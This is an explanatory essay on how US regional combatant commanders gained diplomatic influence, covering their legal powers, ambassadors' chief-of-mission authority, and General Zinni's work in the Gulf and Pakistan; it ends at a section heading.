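# US regional military commanders as "proconsuls": how they gained diplomatic influence, and whether those who deploy AI could do the same

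## What is a regional combatant commander, and why the word "proconsul"?

A combatant command is a US military headquarters that directs forces from several services, either in one region of the world or for one task worldwide. The United States has eleven such commands, and a four-star general or admiral heads each one. Since the 1990s, reporters, diplomats and scholars have argued that the regional commanders came to have more influence over American foreign policy than ambassadors and State Department officials. Some have called the commanders "proconsuls", a term borrowed from ancient Rome.

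The post goes back to the Second World War. American and British planners divided the war against the Axis into regional campaigns and gave each one to a senior officer, who had to combine ground and naval units, often from several countries, into a single force. According to the Hoover Institution's review of *The Mission*, a book on the commanders by the Washington Post reporter Dana Priest, the United States kept this arrangement through the Cold War. President Truman set up the oldest of today's commands, U.S. Pacific Command (2026), on 1 January 1947. The commanders had the title "commander in chief", or CINC (pronounced "sink"), until Donald Rumsfeld took it away in October 2002.

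According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021), regional commanders are responsible for military operations in their areas in peacetime as well as in war. So a commander has a headquarters, a large staff and reasons to visit foreign capitals even when there is no war.

### Who provides the forces and who uses them

The Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force recruit, train and equip troops. The combatant commands use the resulting units. The Pentagon calls the services "force providers" and the commands "force employers".

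For decades the commanders who employed the forces were weak. According to a Small Wars Journal essay, a joint headquarters in Saigon was supposed to run the Vietnam War, but Pacific Command, its superior, kept the naval forces under the Seventh Fleet. The Air Force let Saigon direct only one air division, and only for operations over South Vietnam, while Strategic Air Command kept control of its bombers. The services still divided command in 1980, when they could not agree on one commander for the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. A naval officer commanded the helicopters, an Air Force officer the desert landing site, and an Army officer the ground assault.

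Congress responded with the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1 October 1986, which gave the commanders more power at the expense of the service chiefs, the most senior officers in each service. People usually cite the Gulf War of 1991 as proof that the Act worked, because General Norman Schwarzkopf of Central Command directed Army, Navy and Air Force units with little squabbling. We cannot tell from one lopsided war how much the Act contributed, but the contrast with Saigon is clear.

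The commander's powers now stand in section 164 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the body of federal law on the armed forces. Unless the President or the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise, the commander

- gives "authoritative direction" to the forces assigned to the command, over all aspects of military operations, joint training and logistics;
- organises those forces, lays down the chain of command among them and employs them as the mission requires;
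- has a say in who serves: nobody may take a directly subordinate command, or a post on the headquarters staff, without the commander's agreement, although the Secretary can waive that requirement;
- may suspend any officer assigned to the command from duty and recommend a new posting.

Congress also requires commanders to promptly inform the Secretary of Defense if they consider that authority insufficient to command effectively.

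The Act left at least as much with the services. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of the Army, for example, is still responsible for recruiting, organising, supplying, equipping and training the Army, and for its research and development. Both the services and the commanders therefore train troops. The Army teaches a tank crew to do its job, and the commander has the crew practise alongside aircraft and ships. The services also continue to administer and support their units after assigning them to a command, so the Small Wars Journal essay overstates the change when it says the service chiefs lost "all authority" over deployed forces.

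Money stays mostly with the services too. The Secretary of Defense submits a separate budget proposal for each combatant command but decides what goes in it, and Congress named only a narrow set of activities for it: joint exercises, force training, contingencies and selected operations. A commander who wants a new kind of ship has to persuade other people to buy it. Commanders do this partly through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officer in the armed forces, who acts as their spokesman on what they need. Promotions also go mainly through the services. The commander evaluates the heads of the commands directly below, but sends each evaluation to the secretary of the officer's own service and to the Chairman.

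Suppose the President wants the Navy to escort merchant ships through the Persian Gulf. The President instructs the Secretary of Defense, who instructs the commander of Central Command in Tampa, Florida. Under section 162 of *Title 10*, no one else is in the chain of command between the President and the commander unless the President directs otherwise. The President can send the order through the Chairman, but that gives the Chairman no authority to command. The commander's staff turns the order into a plan, and the commander directs the admiral who heads Central Command's naval component in Bahrain. That admiral's ships escort the merchant ships. The Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer, is not in this chain of command.

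Central Command (CENTCOM) describes itself as a headquarters that has no permanently assigned units and works through component commands that each service supplies. If the plan needs more destroyers, the commander in Tampa can only ask for them. The Secretary of Defense can direct the Navy to assign some. If the nearest ones already belong to Pacific Command, only the Secretary can authorise the transfer, under procedures that the President has approved.

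These powers all concern American forces. Nothing in section 164 lets a commander speak for the United States to a foreign government or give instructions to an embassy. In 1994 Congress added a section on "military-to-military contacts" to the chapter on combatant commands, but removed it in 2016. That same year, it added a list of commanders' primary duties, which includes taking "actions, as necessary, to deter conflict". That phrase would cover many visits and exercises, but it was not yet law when the argument about proconsuls began.

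### The commands and their map

The President uses the Unified Command Plan to divide the world among the commands and set each one's missions and boundaries. The Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Command Plan and Combatant Commands* (2013) explains that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepares the plan, which is classified. *Title 10* requires the Chairman to review missions, boundaries and forces at least every two years and to recommend changes to the President through the Secretary of Defense. Except in wartime, the President must notify and brief Congress within sixty days of creating a command or making a significant revision.

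The Unified Command Plan now in force is the 2022 version, with a revision that President Trump approved on 23 May 2025 in a memorandum printed in the Federal Register as *Unified Command Plan Change* (2025). The commands' boundaries can cut across political ones. *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman, Sean Parnell on the Unified Command Plan* announced that the President had moved Greenland from European Command's area to Northern Command's. Greenland belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, but the statement did not announce a move for the rest of the kingdom.

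Four of today's six regional commands on Earth already existed in 2000, when Priest's reporting appeared.

| Regional command | Headquarters | In 2000? |
|---|---|---|
| European Command | Stuttgart, Germany | Yes |
| Pacific Command | Camp H.M. Smith, Hawaii | Yes |
| Central Command | Tampa, Florida | Yes |
| Southern Command | Miami, Florida | Yes |
| Northern Command | Peterson base, Colorado | No, created in 2002 |
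| Africa Command | Stuttgart, Germany | No, created around 2008 |

At a Defense Department briefing on 17 April 2002, Rumsfeld presented the plan that created Northern Command, whose first task is defending the United States itself. Africa Command took over all of Central Command's seven African countries except Egypt. Pacific Command was called Indo-Pacific Command from 2018 until June 2026, when the Pentagon restored the old name, and some official pages still use "Indo-Pacific Command".

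The other commands are functional, meaning that each does one kind of work everywhere. Transportation Command moves troops and supplies, Strategic Command deters and detects strategic attacks, Cyber Command works in computer networks, and Special Operations Command oversees the services' special operations forces. Official sources differ on Space Command. CENTCOM lists it among seven geographic commands, whereas *What is a Combatant Command?* (2025), from the public affairs office of Africa Command (AFRICOM), lists six geographic commands and counts Space Command as functional. President Trump's order of December 2018 established it as a functional command. The lower count is more useful for a question about diplomacy, because there are no foreign governments in space.

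A twelfth command may follow. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and artificial intelligence (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, Defense One, 2026). It would be the first new command since Space Command in 2019 (*Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, The Korea Times, 2026). Congress still has to approve it, and the target date is 1 October 2027 (*Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*, The Vanguard USA). Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", which would mean some control over people, money and purchasing as well as operations. The command would then both provide forces and use them, two jobs that Congress separated in 1986.

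The Defense Department publishes a one-line mission for each command. The regional commands' missions go well beyond fighting, and most of their wording would also suit a foreign ministry. Central Command "builds cooperation among nations throughout the Middle East". Southern Command works with its partners to "promote human rights", among other things, and Pacific Command to "promote development".

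### The diplomats' side

The State Department has no equivalent of a regional commander. Its basic unit is the embassy, one per country, led by an ambassador who has legal authority over most US government staff there but not over forces under a regional commander. Regional bureaus in Washington, each led by an assistant secretary of state, sit above the embassies. The Small Wars Journal essay describes more than a hundred national missions "weakly overseen by dozens of competing bureaus", with ambassadors who can go directly to the Secretary of State or the President. The essay was arguing for a reorganisation, so there was reason to portray the bureaus as weak. Even so, the State Department's structure differs from that of Central Command, where one officer with a headquarters and a staff deals with all 21 countries in the command's area.

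Africa Command's public affairs office says this is convenient for partner countries, which can coordinate through one command instead of several American military organisations. It is less clear whether diplomacy needs the same arrangement. One reader of the essay, who reported having worked at the headquarters of both departments, objected in the comments that foreign policy deals with countries, while regions are drawn for administrative purposes. The reader pointed out that a policy for the Red Sea already requires Africa Command and Central Command to coordinate.

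### The label

A proconsul was an official who governed a province on Rome's behalf and commanded the army stationed there. Calling an American general a proconsul is a figure of speech. It suggests someone who represents a distant capital to a whole region and has troops at hand.

Priest popularised the comparison in a series of articles for the Washington Post in 2000, describing commanders doing work that looked like diplomacy. Hansen (2007), reviewing *America's Viceroys* by the political scientist Derek Reveron, credits her with the comparison and presents the book as a historical and contemporary examination of it. The reviewer of *The Mission* in Brookings' *Taking the Lead* thought few people had examined the subject seriously before Priest.

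Reveron used the word "viceroy", which means someone who rules in a monarch's name, and the Hoover Institution's reviewer preferred "prefects". Like "proconsul", both titles belong to people who governed. A regional commander, by contrast, collects no taxes and judges no foreign subjects, and countries such as Egypt and Colombia have their own governments. The commander also works under a Secretary of Defense who can countermand any order the same day, which no one in Rome could do to a governor in Syria. The remaining similarity is the claim that foreign leaders and Washington officials treated the commander as the most important American in the region.

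That claim often appears with another one, about the Pentagon. The Washington Monthly's reviewer saw the organising idea of Priest's book as the observation that real power in the military had passed from the chiefs of staff to the regional commanders. The Goldwater-Nichols Act explains much of that shift. Congress meant the commanders to gain power at the expense of the chiefs, not the ambassadors, and the Act transferred none of the State Department's authority to them.

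## Who is in charge in a foreign country, the ambassador or the commander?

Embassies and commands have long disagreed about how far the exception for a regional commander's forces limits an ambassador's authority.

### The statute and the President's letter

Under the Foreign Service Act of 1980 (now 22 U.S.C. § 3927), the official in charge is the "chief of mission", meaning the ambassador or the diplomat who stands in when there is none. Under the President's direction, the chief of mission has "full responsibility for the direction, coordination, and supervision" of everyone in the country who works for the executive branch. Congress excepted "employees under the command of a United States area military commander", an older name for a regional commander. In 2002 it also excepted correspondents of Voice of America, a government broadcaster, to protect their independence as journalists.

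Under the military exception, an ambassador cannot give orders to a visiting infantry company, but still has a legal right to know what it is doing. Every agency with employees in a country must keep the chief of mission "fully and currently informed" of all their activities, and Congress exempted nobody from that duty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Diplomatic Missions*, it applies to regional commanders too.

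Some people in uniform do work for the ambassador, including the embassy's Marine guards, the staff who run American military aid, and the defense attaché, an officer who advises the ambassador and deals with the host country's armed forces.

The President also gives each ambassador a letter of instruction. The State Department considers this letter more important than the statute, because it traces an ambassador's authority to the President's constitutional powers in foreign affairs.

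The letter grew out of the confusion after the Second World War, when many agencies began sending their own people abroad. *Chief of Mission Authority as a Model for National Security Integration* (Lamb and Marks, 2010) describes how separate diplomatic, military and economic missions in Greece each followed their own agenda. The head of the economic mission controlled the aid, so Greek officials dealt with him and bypassed the ambassador. In February 1951 the State Department, the Defense Department and the agency that ran the Marshall Plan agreed in a memorandum called the Clay Paper that the ambassador would lead all their missions in a country. The heads of the agencies at an embassy are now called the country team.

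President Eisenhower began sending individual letters to ambassadors. He gave them responsibility for all executive branch personnel with three exceptions, one of them for people under an area military commander. Congress later used almost the same words in the 1980 Act.

President Kennedy was more emphatic in his letter of 29 May 1961, which told each ambassador "you are in charge of the entire United States diplomatic mission" and promised "full support and backing", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2007), the magazine of the American diplomats' association. A State Department official wrote in 1965 that Kennedy had turned the ambassador from the chairman of the country team into "the man in charge". But Kennedy did not give ambassadors command of combat forces. If an ambassador thought military activity might damage relations with the country, he was to raise it with the commander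 and, if necessary, ask for a decision at a higher level.

Every president up to 2007 followed Kennedy's example, according to The Foreign Service Journal. The Congressional Research Service examined templates of the letter from two administrations. Both require the ambassador and the regional commander to "keep each other currently and fully informed." Neither official can overrule the other, and the templates require them to report any difference they cannot settle to the Secretaries of State and Defense.

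### Sending a small team to a country at peace

Suppose the commander of Africa Command wants to send twelve special operations soldiers to a peaceful West African country to train its army for three weeks. Under a Special Operations Command directive on this kind of training, the planners coordinate with the ambassador and the country team while preparing the visit, and with the State Department during the approval process. The host government must also agree.

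Each soldier then needs "country clearance", the embassy's permission to enter the country. State Department rules require it even for short visits, and the ambassador can refuse it. *Embassies as Command Posts in the Anti-Terror Campaign*, a 2006 study by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's staff, quotes one ambassador as saying, "if you're in country, you work for the ambassador."

That is not quite the law. Once the twelve soldiers have landed, they still take their orders from Africa Command. The Americans involved in the visit answer to different people, and the ambassador has a different power over each group:

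| Who | Who directs them | What the ambassador can do |
|---|---|---|
| Defense attaché | Ambassador | Direct their work |
| Military aid staff at the embassy | Ambassador | Direct their work and approve changes in their number |
| The visiting special operations team | Commander of Africa Command | Refuse or suspend clearance, and require information |
| A team on a mission that the President has given to Special Operations Command | Head of Special Operations Command | Depends on the President's order |

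The last case is rare. A more common difficulty arises when a team stays. Under National Security Decision Directive 38 of 1982, an agency needs the chief of mission's approval to change the size, composition or mandate of its staff at an embassy. The Senate staff wanted to use this process for the new military teams, which would have put them clearly under the ambassador. The Defense Department objected that some of the teams were part of a combatant command.

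The ambassador's say also depends on what the soldiers do. If they support local forces helping American troops fight terrorists, Congress requires the ambassador's agreement. For direct attacks on terrorists, the Defense Department's guidelines in 2006 required the Secretary of Defense to approve the attack and officials to "coordinate" it with the ambassador. The State Department held that ambassadors had full authority over everything the US government did in the country. These positions could conflict if an ambassador objected to a raid, because an officer could coordinate the raid by telling the ambassador about it, without accepting that the ambassador could stop it.

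Suppose the ambassador approves the training visit but then learns that the team plans to work near a disputed border. The ambassador asks the commander to move the exercise, and the commander refuses. They report the disagreement to the Secretaries of State and Defense. If the Secretaries cannot agree either, the President decides. Meanwhile, the ambassador can threaten to suspend the soldiers' clearance, which gives the commander a reason to compromise before anyone in Washington has to decide.

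Charles Ray, a retired Army officer and former ambassador to Cambodia, argued in *Defining lines of authority* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009) that this arrangement leaves "a serious jurisdictional gap". He thought the result of an appeal to Washington depended too much on the personalities of the two Secretaries and on which of them had more influence. Troops who come to help after a natural disaster are under the ambassador's authority, but Ray admitted he did not know whether the ambassador would remain in charge if they met an armed enemy.

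### What Senate staff found in twenty countries

In June 2006, senior officials from the State and Defense Departments assured Senator Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, that ambassadors were using their full authority over military activities. Lugar sent six of his staff to check. They visited twenty countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and the Middle East, and the headquarters of four combatant commands.

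The staff found many more soldiers in embassies than before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Every ambassador they interviewed reported an increase except the one in Thailand. The head of a small embassy in Africa expected people in uniform to outnumber civilians within a year. Special Operations Command had supplied the regional commands with about 1,000 troops for work in 50 countries outside Iraq and Afghanistan. The Pentagon had also sent "military information support teams" of three or four people to 18 countries to counter terrorist propaganda, and planned to reach 30.

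Most ambassadors welcomed the extra people and money, and seemed to know what the military was doing and to be able to lead it. In three embassies, though, Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff thought the ambassador was overwhelmed by the number of military personnel and by "insistent requests from combatant commanders". One ambassador had never heard of a new Pentagon fund for training and equipping foreign forces, although the host country was receiving money from it. In several embassies, civilian staff thought their job was only to review choices the military had already made.

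Some civilians doubted that the new arrivals were worth the trouble. They complained that military personnel rarely spoke the language or knew the region, and that many left after six months. Officials in several countries said that instructing and watching them took more time than their work saved. Lebanon was an exception. Military staff there helped find safe routes when the embassy evacuated several thousand Americans during the 2006 war.

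The study contains two clear cases of an ambassador saying no. An ambassador in Africa suspended one military official's clearance, and the official was gone the next day. Another learned, well after the President's announcement, that the country was due to receive military aid under a regional counterterrorism programme. The ambassador objected and won. The study contains no case of an ambassador expelling a whole team.

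The second case also shows that ambassadors were weakest when the commands designed programmes for whole regions. Programmes for a single country usually passed through the embassy, and in Yemen they started there. Embassy staff worked out what the Yemeni forces needed, and the ambassador approved each request before it went to Washington. For one regional programme, however, European Command briefed the ambassador responsible for São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off West Africa, a month after the President had announced the country's participation. The administration had told Lugar in writing that if an ambassador and a commander disagreed about this kind of aid, "the ambassador's views would prevail", but that promise was of little use to an ambassador who did not yet know about the plan.

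Embassies and commands could also disagree about whether to help a country's army at all. One command called a poor and unstable state in Central Africa "a model country for security assistance". Civilians at the embassy were much less enthusiastic because the government was repressive and fighting rebels. When the Senate staff visited, they saw a government soldier in training with an American-labelled backpack and worried that people would associate the United States with the regime.

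The staff found no sense among foreign governments that the military dominated American policy in their countries, though one ambassador said his influence was beginning to wane because foreign officials were "following the money" towards special operations and intelligence. These findings describe a problem at an early stage. The committee oversees the State Department and had its own reasons to defend ambassadors, but its staff still judged that most of the ambassadors they met were in control. The study is therefore poor evidence that commanders had already displaced ambassadors inside their own embassies.

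### Why ambassadors may not be able to use their authority

In April 2008 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice told Congress that ambassadors had authority over other agencies "in theory" but sometimes not in practice. The Washington Times (2008) then heard by email from about a dozen ambassadors and their deputies, all unnamed. One ambassador in Asia said that chiefs of mission had "little or no influence" over the things that mattered most to other agencies' employees, such as promotion and their next posting, which officials in Washington decided.

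Lamb and Marks make a similar point about performance reports, which ambassadors do not effectively control for staff from other agencies. An Army officer at an embassy may therefore have good reason to please a superior elsewhere, even though the officer is legally obliged to follow the ambassador. The officer may also see the ambassador as representing the State Department rather than the President, and so give the ambassador's wishes less weight.

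Money causes the same difficulty, since an ambassador who does not control another agency's budget has little to offer its staff. An official at the agency's headquarters can also telephone a colleague at the embassy with an instruction, and the ambassador may never hear of it. Tony Gillespie, who was ambassador to Grenada when the United States invaded in 1983, told The Foreign Service Journal that without firm rules someone in Washington could "treat the embassy as their own foreign office".

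Concern for their careers can also make ambassadors reluctant to refuse a four-star general, if the people who evaluate them would rather avoid a dispute. In *Ambassadorial Power in NSDD-38*, a 2008 letter to *The Foreign Service Journal*, a former ambassador wrote that he formally answered to the President but got nearly all his instructions from the assistant secretary for African affairs. The State Department's desk officers, who handle a country's affairs from Washington, drafted his performance evaluations.

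Edward Peck, a former ambassador to Mauritania, complained in *Chief-of-Mission Authority* (2007) that ambassadors could not count on the State Department's support in a dispute with another agency. He recalled an assistant secretary who told all his ambassadors, in a message copied to other agencies, that they worked for him. Peck thought this weakened the ambassadors, because other agencies had less reason to obey someone who worked for an assistant secretary than someone who worked for the President. He suspected that if the President gave an ambassador's powers to the senior military officer in each country, the Defense Department would make every effort to expand them.

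Barbara Bodine, who was ambassador to Yemen when al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS Cole there in 2000, blamed the White House as well. She told The Foreign Service Journal that the President's letter used to be a "trump card", because everyone knew Washington would back the ambassador. After Rumsfeld's time at the Pentagon, she said, it no longer had the same force, and in the worst cases officials from other agencies laughed at it. Bodine had clashed with military and FBI investigators over the Cole, so she was not a neutral witness. But her explanation fits the wording of the letter, which sends unresolved disputes to Washington. The letter's force therefore depends on how much support an ambassador can expect there.

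The growth of temporary teams made this harder. In November 2006 the Defense Department held only 6 percent of the positions at overseas posts, while diplomats and the State Department's shared support staff held 78 percent. But The Foreign Service Journal noted that many military personnel were abroad on temporary duty, so the real growth may have been larger than these figures suggest. People on short visits had less reason to fit in. One interviewee told The Foreign Service Journal that the Pentagon's special teams and visiting investigators were "not really part of the country team", and that some were staying much longer than before.

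### Ambassadors who prevailed, and an admiral who called first

Other diplomats thought the existing powers were enough for someone willing to use them. An ambassador in the Middle East told The Washington Times that he or she had run three missions and "never felt any lack of authority". The former ambassador who complained about his evaluations also said that Directive 38, "when deftly wielded", left no doubt about who was in charge. George Staples, who had led three embassies in Africa, told The Foreign Service Journal that 99 percent of the time agencies worked hard to keep the ambassador's trust, and that operations behind an ambassador's back were extremely rare.

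These ambassadors also took practical steps to support their legal authority. Staples advised new ambassadors to hand out copies of the President's letter at their first country team meeting. Steven Pifer, ambassador to Ukraine from 1998 to 2000, held separate half-hour meetings in which the defense attaché could explain the military's programmes to him. Such meetings help with ignorance, the main weakness the Senate staff saw in the three overwhelmed ambassadors, but they do less about the problems of careers and budgets.

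In 1996 Ray was in charge of the embassy in Sierra Leone when the United States evacuated civilians from neighbouring Liberia. Troops staged the operation from Freetown, Sierra Leone's capital. An Army special operations unit from European Command worked smoothly with the embassy, but the Marine commander who replaced it did not at first accept Ray's direction. Ray wrote in Armed Forces Journal that it took "patience and an iron hand" to convince the commander that the embassy had authority over evacuations.

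Another Marine officer then wanted his helicopter crews to practise gunnery along an empty stretch of coast, but Ray refused. Sierra Leone was in a civil war and had a new government, and both sides could have misread American gunfire. The area was also one of the country's last rainforests. The officer was shocked, but Ray's veto held. On an earlier posting to Thailand, Ray had needed the ambassador's help to stop a commander from putting uniformed American patrols on the streets of Chiang Mai after off-duty troops got into a bar fight.

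Ray won these disputes but still thought the rules were too vague. He had served twenty years in the military and could speak to officers in their own terms, and he believed a less forceful diplomat might have had much more trouble. His legal position in Sierra Leone was also strong, because an evacuation falls under the embassy's authority. His story is good evidence that a determined diplomat can stop a colonel, but weaker evidence about what happens when a four-star commander wants something and has the Secretary of Defense's support.

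Senior officers did not always seek conflict with ambassadors. Admiral James Foggo commanded the Sixth Fleet from 2014 to 2016 and American naval forces in Europe and Africa from 2017 to 2020, a post below the regional commanders. Writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2025), he recalled that whenever he travelled, he made it a priority to stop first at the embassy to see the ambassador and meet the country team. He changed his schedule and talking points to suit the diplomats where he could. His account suggests that he could have bypassed the embassy but thought he did better by working with it. He was writing about himself in a magazine for diplomats, however, and other officers may have behaved differently.

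When Foggo could not travel, his political adviser, a State Department official on his staff, organised conferences at his headquarters in Naples for American ambassadors from the Black Sea, the Balkans, and southern Europe and North Africa. Defense attachés and the heads of allied navies also came. European Command had hosted a similar conference for ambassadors from Central and East Africa in October 2006. A commander could respect each ambassador's authority within a country and still be the one who brought together ambassadors from across a region.

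## What did the regional commanders do that looked like diplomacy?

In the late 1990s the regional commanders met foreign leaders, arranged the use of bases, held conferences and delivered warnings from Washington. People who called them proconsuls tended to treat three claims as one: that foreign leaders readily received the commanders, that the commanders changed American policy, and that they acted against the wishes of American diplomats. Each can be true without the others. An admiral who delivers a message drafted by the White House has access to a foreign leader but hasn't decided anything. If he persuades the White House to send him despite the ambassador's objections, he has influenced a policy decision.

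### How Dana Priest gathered her evidence

Much of the evidence comes from Dana Priest, who covered the Pentagon for the Washington Post for eight years. In a 2003 C-SPAN interview about her book *The Mission*, she said that at a briefing for Army generals on another subject, she noticed small deployments of special forces that she had never heard of. She found that these troops were working in 125 countries, including Pakistan, Colombia and Indonesia, where Congress had wanted to cut off relations. She then learned that the military was sending hundreds of officers to help former Soviet bloc countries reform their armed forces. Priest decided that a reporter could not see this work from Washington.

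In 2000 Dana Priest travelled with all four regional commanders: General Anthony Zinni of Central Command, Admiral Dennis Blair of Pacific Command, General Charles Wilhelm of Southern Command and General Wesley Clark of European Command. She spent months trying to get on their trips. None had taken a reporter before, and she was the only one on each trip. The commanders had their own aircraft and travelled with about 35 people, including communications staff, medics and aides. Her longest trip, with Zinni, lasted two weeks and included Central Asia and Bahrain. Her newspaper series appeared that year, and she visited twenty countries for her book, *The Mission*.

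A reporter on the commander's plane can see things that official documents might not reveal for years. Priest heard Blair's staff brief him before a difficult visit, and she interviewed both Blair and the ambassador who had tried to stop the visit. The Brookings reviewer credited her with "copious field reporting". But she observed only four men, all of whom had agreed to it.

Some commanders also talked more than others. Zinni was about to retire, and the Clinton administration had not allowed him to speak to the press during his last two years as commander. Priest thought he wanted to share what his world had become. Zinni's successor, General Tommy Franks, rarely spoke to reporters, and Priest agreed with a C-SPAN interviewer that Zinni appeared throughout her book while Franks was absent. Readers therefore learn most about the commander who was most eager to talk about his own diplomacy.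 The Hoover Institution's reviewer wondered whether the generals' rank had sometimes dazzled her.

Priest also could not tell from the trips how much difference the commanders made, because she could watch a commander meet a president but not the ambassador's meetings with the same president in the months before and after. In his Washington Monthly review, James Fallows admired the book but thought it drew few conclusions. He noticed that Priest seemed to forget her plan of telling the story through the commanders after a few chapters, and that nearly a third of the book was about the Balkans.

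Priest went further in public, telling an audience that the military "dominates our foreign policy in a way that would surprise most people", according to The Daily Princetonian's *Armed forces dominate U.S. foreign policy* (2003). Her travels are good evidence that commanders did a great deal of diplomatic work, but weaker evidence that they decided the policy behind it.

### Zinni in Central Asia and the Gulf

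Zinni had a reputation as a diplomat before Priest travelled with him. The headline of *Clarity is watchword for Gulf commander* (Deseret News, December 1998) described him as a military man who "also functions as a skillful diplomat". He led Central Command from August 1997 until the summer of 2000, when its area covered 25 countries in the Middle East, East Africa, and South and Central Asia.

Zinni had orders to do this kind of work. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation with Anthony Zinni*, he recalled that Defense Secretary William Cohen's strategy review had given him the tasks "shape, respond and prepare". He understood "respond" as dealing with a crisis and "prepare" as being ready for one. "Shape" was new to him and meant going out to make the region more stable. He could not tell what the ambassadors and the State Department's bureaus were supposed to do alongside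 him.

According to a review of Zinni's memoir *Battle Ready* in The New York Review of Books, he thought the United States had too few diplomatic contacts in the region, so he set out to get to know its leaders personally. He divided the command's area into four parts and gave each its own strategy. When American troops came for a joint exercise, they might also train local soldiers or build a school or clinic. Zinni organised conferences on disaster relief, environmental security and human rights. According to Fallows, he also rode camels and went falcon hunting with Saudi royalty to understand Arab society better.

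In May 2000 General Zinni, the commander of US Central Command, was in Tashkent for a conference on regional security and talks with Uzbek officials. Afterwards he told journalists, as a foreign minister might have, that other countries should do more to help Central Asia against extremists, terrorists and traffickers, according to Washington File's *U.S. Army Central Command CINC General Zinni at Tashkent Media Roundtable* (2000).

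The American ambassador in Tashkent, Joseph Presel, does not seem to have resented the military's interest. *Turf Battles* (Casavis, 2003), a review of Priest's book for *The Foreign Service Journal*, repeats Presel's joke that he wished he could get someone from the State Department "to pay this much attention". Casavis took this as a sign that diplomats had ruefully accepted second place. But the joke was aimed at the State Department, and an ambassador in a country that Washington often ignored could also use a visiting general to get things done.

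Zinni came closest to negotiating in the Gulf. Under the terms that ended the 1991 war, United Nations inspectors were looking for Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and American U-2 spy planes flew over Iraq to help them. In early November 1997 Iraq ordered the American inspectors to leave and threatened to shoot down the U-2. According to *Desert Fox*, the opening chapter of Clancy's *Battle Ready*, Zinni wanted to attack Iraq immediately or punish it some other way. Officials in Washington decided to fly the plane as planned and attack only if Iraq fired at it.

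The attack would need other countries' bases, airspace and territorial waters, so Zinni flew to the Gulf to ask for them. The region's rulers were nervous. They sympathised with ordinary Iraqis and thought another round of limited bombing would only make Saddam Hussein stronger, though they would have supported an attack that removed him. They eventually agreed to a strike if Iraq fired on the U-2, but wanted to keep the extent of their help private. On the day of the flight Zinni sat with senior Saudi leaders at their defence ministry in Riyadh, ready to order the attack, but Iraq did not fire.

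Zinni made several such rounds of the Gulf as commander, and in February 1998 he and Cohen visited eleven countries in four days to gain support for another possible strike. Gulf rulers were, unsurprisingly, used to dealing with an American general, since by Priest's figures their countries had bought $125 billion worth of American weapons since 1973. She told C-SPAN that the United States' relationship with the Middle East was largely military, and that she had been in briefings where officials had removed the goal of promoting democracy from the charts for that region.

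Few American officials could have obtained those agreements as quickly, but Zinni was asking for help with a plan he would have drawn up differently. Clancy wrote the book with Zinni and tells the story from Zinni's side, which makes its account of Washington overruling him more believable.

Zinni had more say over how to fight. In November 1998 he met at Camp David with President Clinton and the most senior members of the cabinet to choose between a heavier and a lighter attack on Iraq. He preferred the heavier one. The cabinet could not agree, and Clinton approved a compromise to start with the lighter attack and keep the heavier one available. Commanders are supposed to advise on such questions, so this was not diplomacy, but few ambassadors get to argue their case to the President in person.

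He had much less success when he tried to influence broader policy. Soon after taking command he proposed a six-point programme that would have paid less attention to Saddam and more to the rest of the region, and his superiors told him to stick to carrying out policy. Later he began to worry about what would happen if the Iraqi government collapsed, and in 1999 he brought together experts from across the government for a war game called Desert Crossing. They worked through problems such as refugees, electricity and fighting between Sunnis and Shias. The experts were willing to help him describe the problem, but none of them had the authority to produce a plan, and nobody in Washington took it further. His own staff started a plan, but it disappeared after he left.

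### Zinni and Pakistan

In Pakistan, Zinni's personal contacts mattered more because official relations were poor. According to the Hoover Institution's reviewer, Priest described how Zinni often used his past ties to Pakistani officers to deal with trouble between the United States and countries in the subcontinent. He had to do this without crossing Cohen or exceeding his legal authority. One of his most useful contacts was Pervez Musharraf, the army chief who seized power in a coup in October 1999.

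A friendship of this kind gives a government someone to call when its diplomats are not getting through. It is harder to show that Zinni's contacts changed what either country did. He complained about "ill-thought-out sanctions" that limited his dealings with foreign armies, and the reviewer in The New York Review of Books assumed he meant Pakistan in particular. If so, he disliked American policy towards Pakistan and could not change it. The United States embraced Pakistan as an essential ally only after the 11 September 2001 attacks, more than a year after he had left the command. He also tried and failed to prevent the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea that broke out in 1998.

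### Did Zinni work against the diplomats?

Zinni's main quarrels were with the Pentagon. The reviewer of *Battle Ready* wrote that the local ambassador was "always involved" in his work with foreign governments. That is Zinni's side of the story. He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that he sent the draft of his first strategic plan for Central Command to every ambassador in the region and to the State Department before he sent it to the Pentagon. He wanted the diplomats to contribute to it and check that it made sense.

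The Joint Staff, the officers who work for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Zinni he could not do that. They wanted to see the plan first and decide whether the State Department could see it. Zinni replied that he had four stars, asked if anyone below the Secretary of Defense could stop him, and was told no. According to Zinni, the Pentagon then warned an assistant secretary that the Defense Department would never talk to him again if he accepted the plan, and the man backed off.

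Zinni's account makes him look good, and he asked the ambassadors to comment on his plan for the region, not to write it. Still, an officer who wanted to take over the diplomats' work would hardly have begun by showing them his plans.

Before al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in August 1998, Zinni and the ambassador to Kenya had both warned that the Nairobi embassy was vulnerable, but the State Department ignored them. Earlier that year, when floods devastated Kenya, the Pentagon opposed using Central Command's forces to help. Zinni went ahead with a rescue operation that cost $800,000 and, by his own estimate, saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

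Zinni believed that commanders had political power. The Hoover Institution's reviewer quotes him telling Priest that the "suits" (civilian officials) would not want to give commanders political authority, but "we already have it." According to Casavis, Zinni used the word "proconsuls" for himself and his fellow commanders. He may have been right about their power in the region, but in Washington he usually lost on Iraq and Pakistan.

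### Wilhelm and the work of the lower ranks

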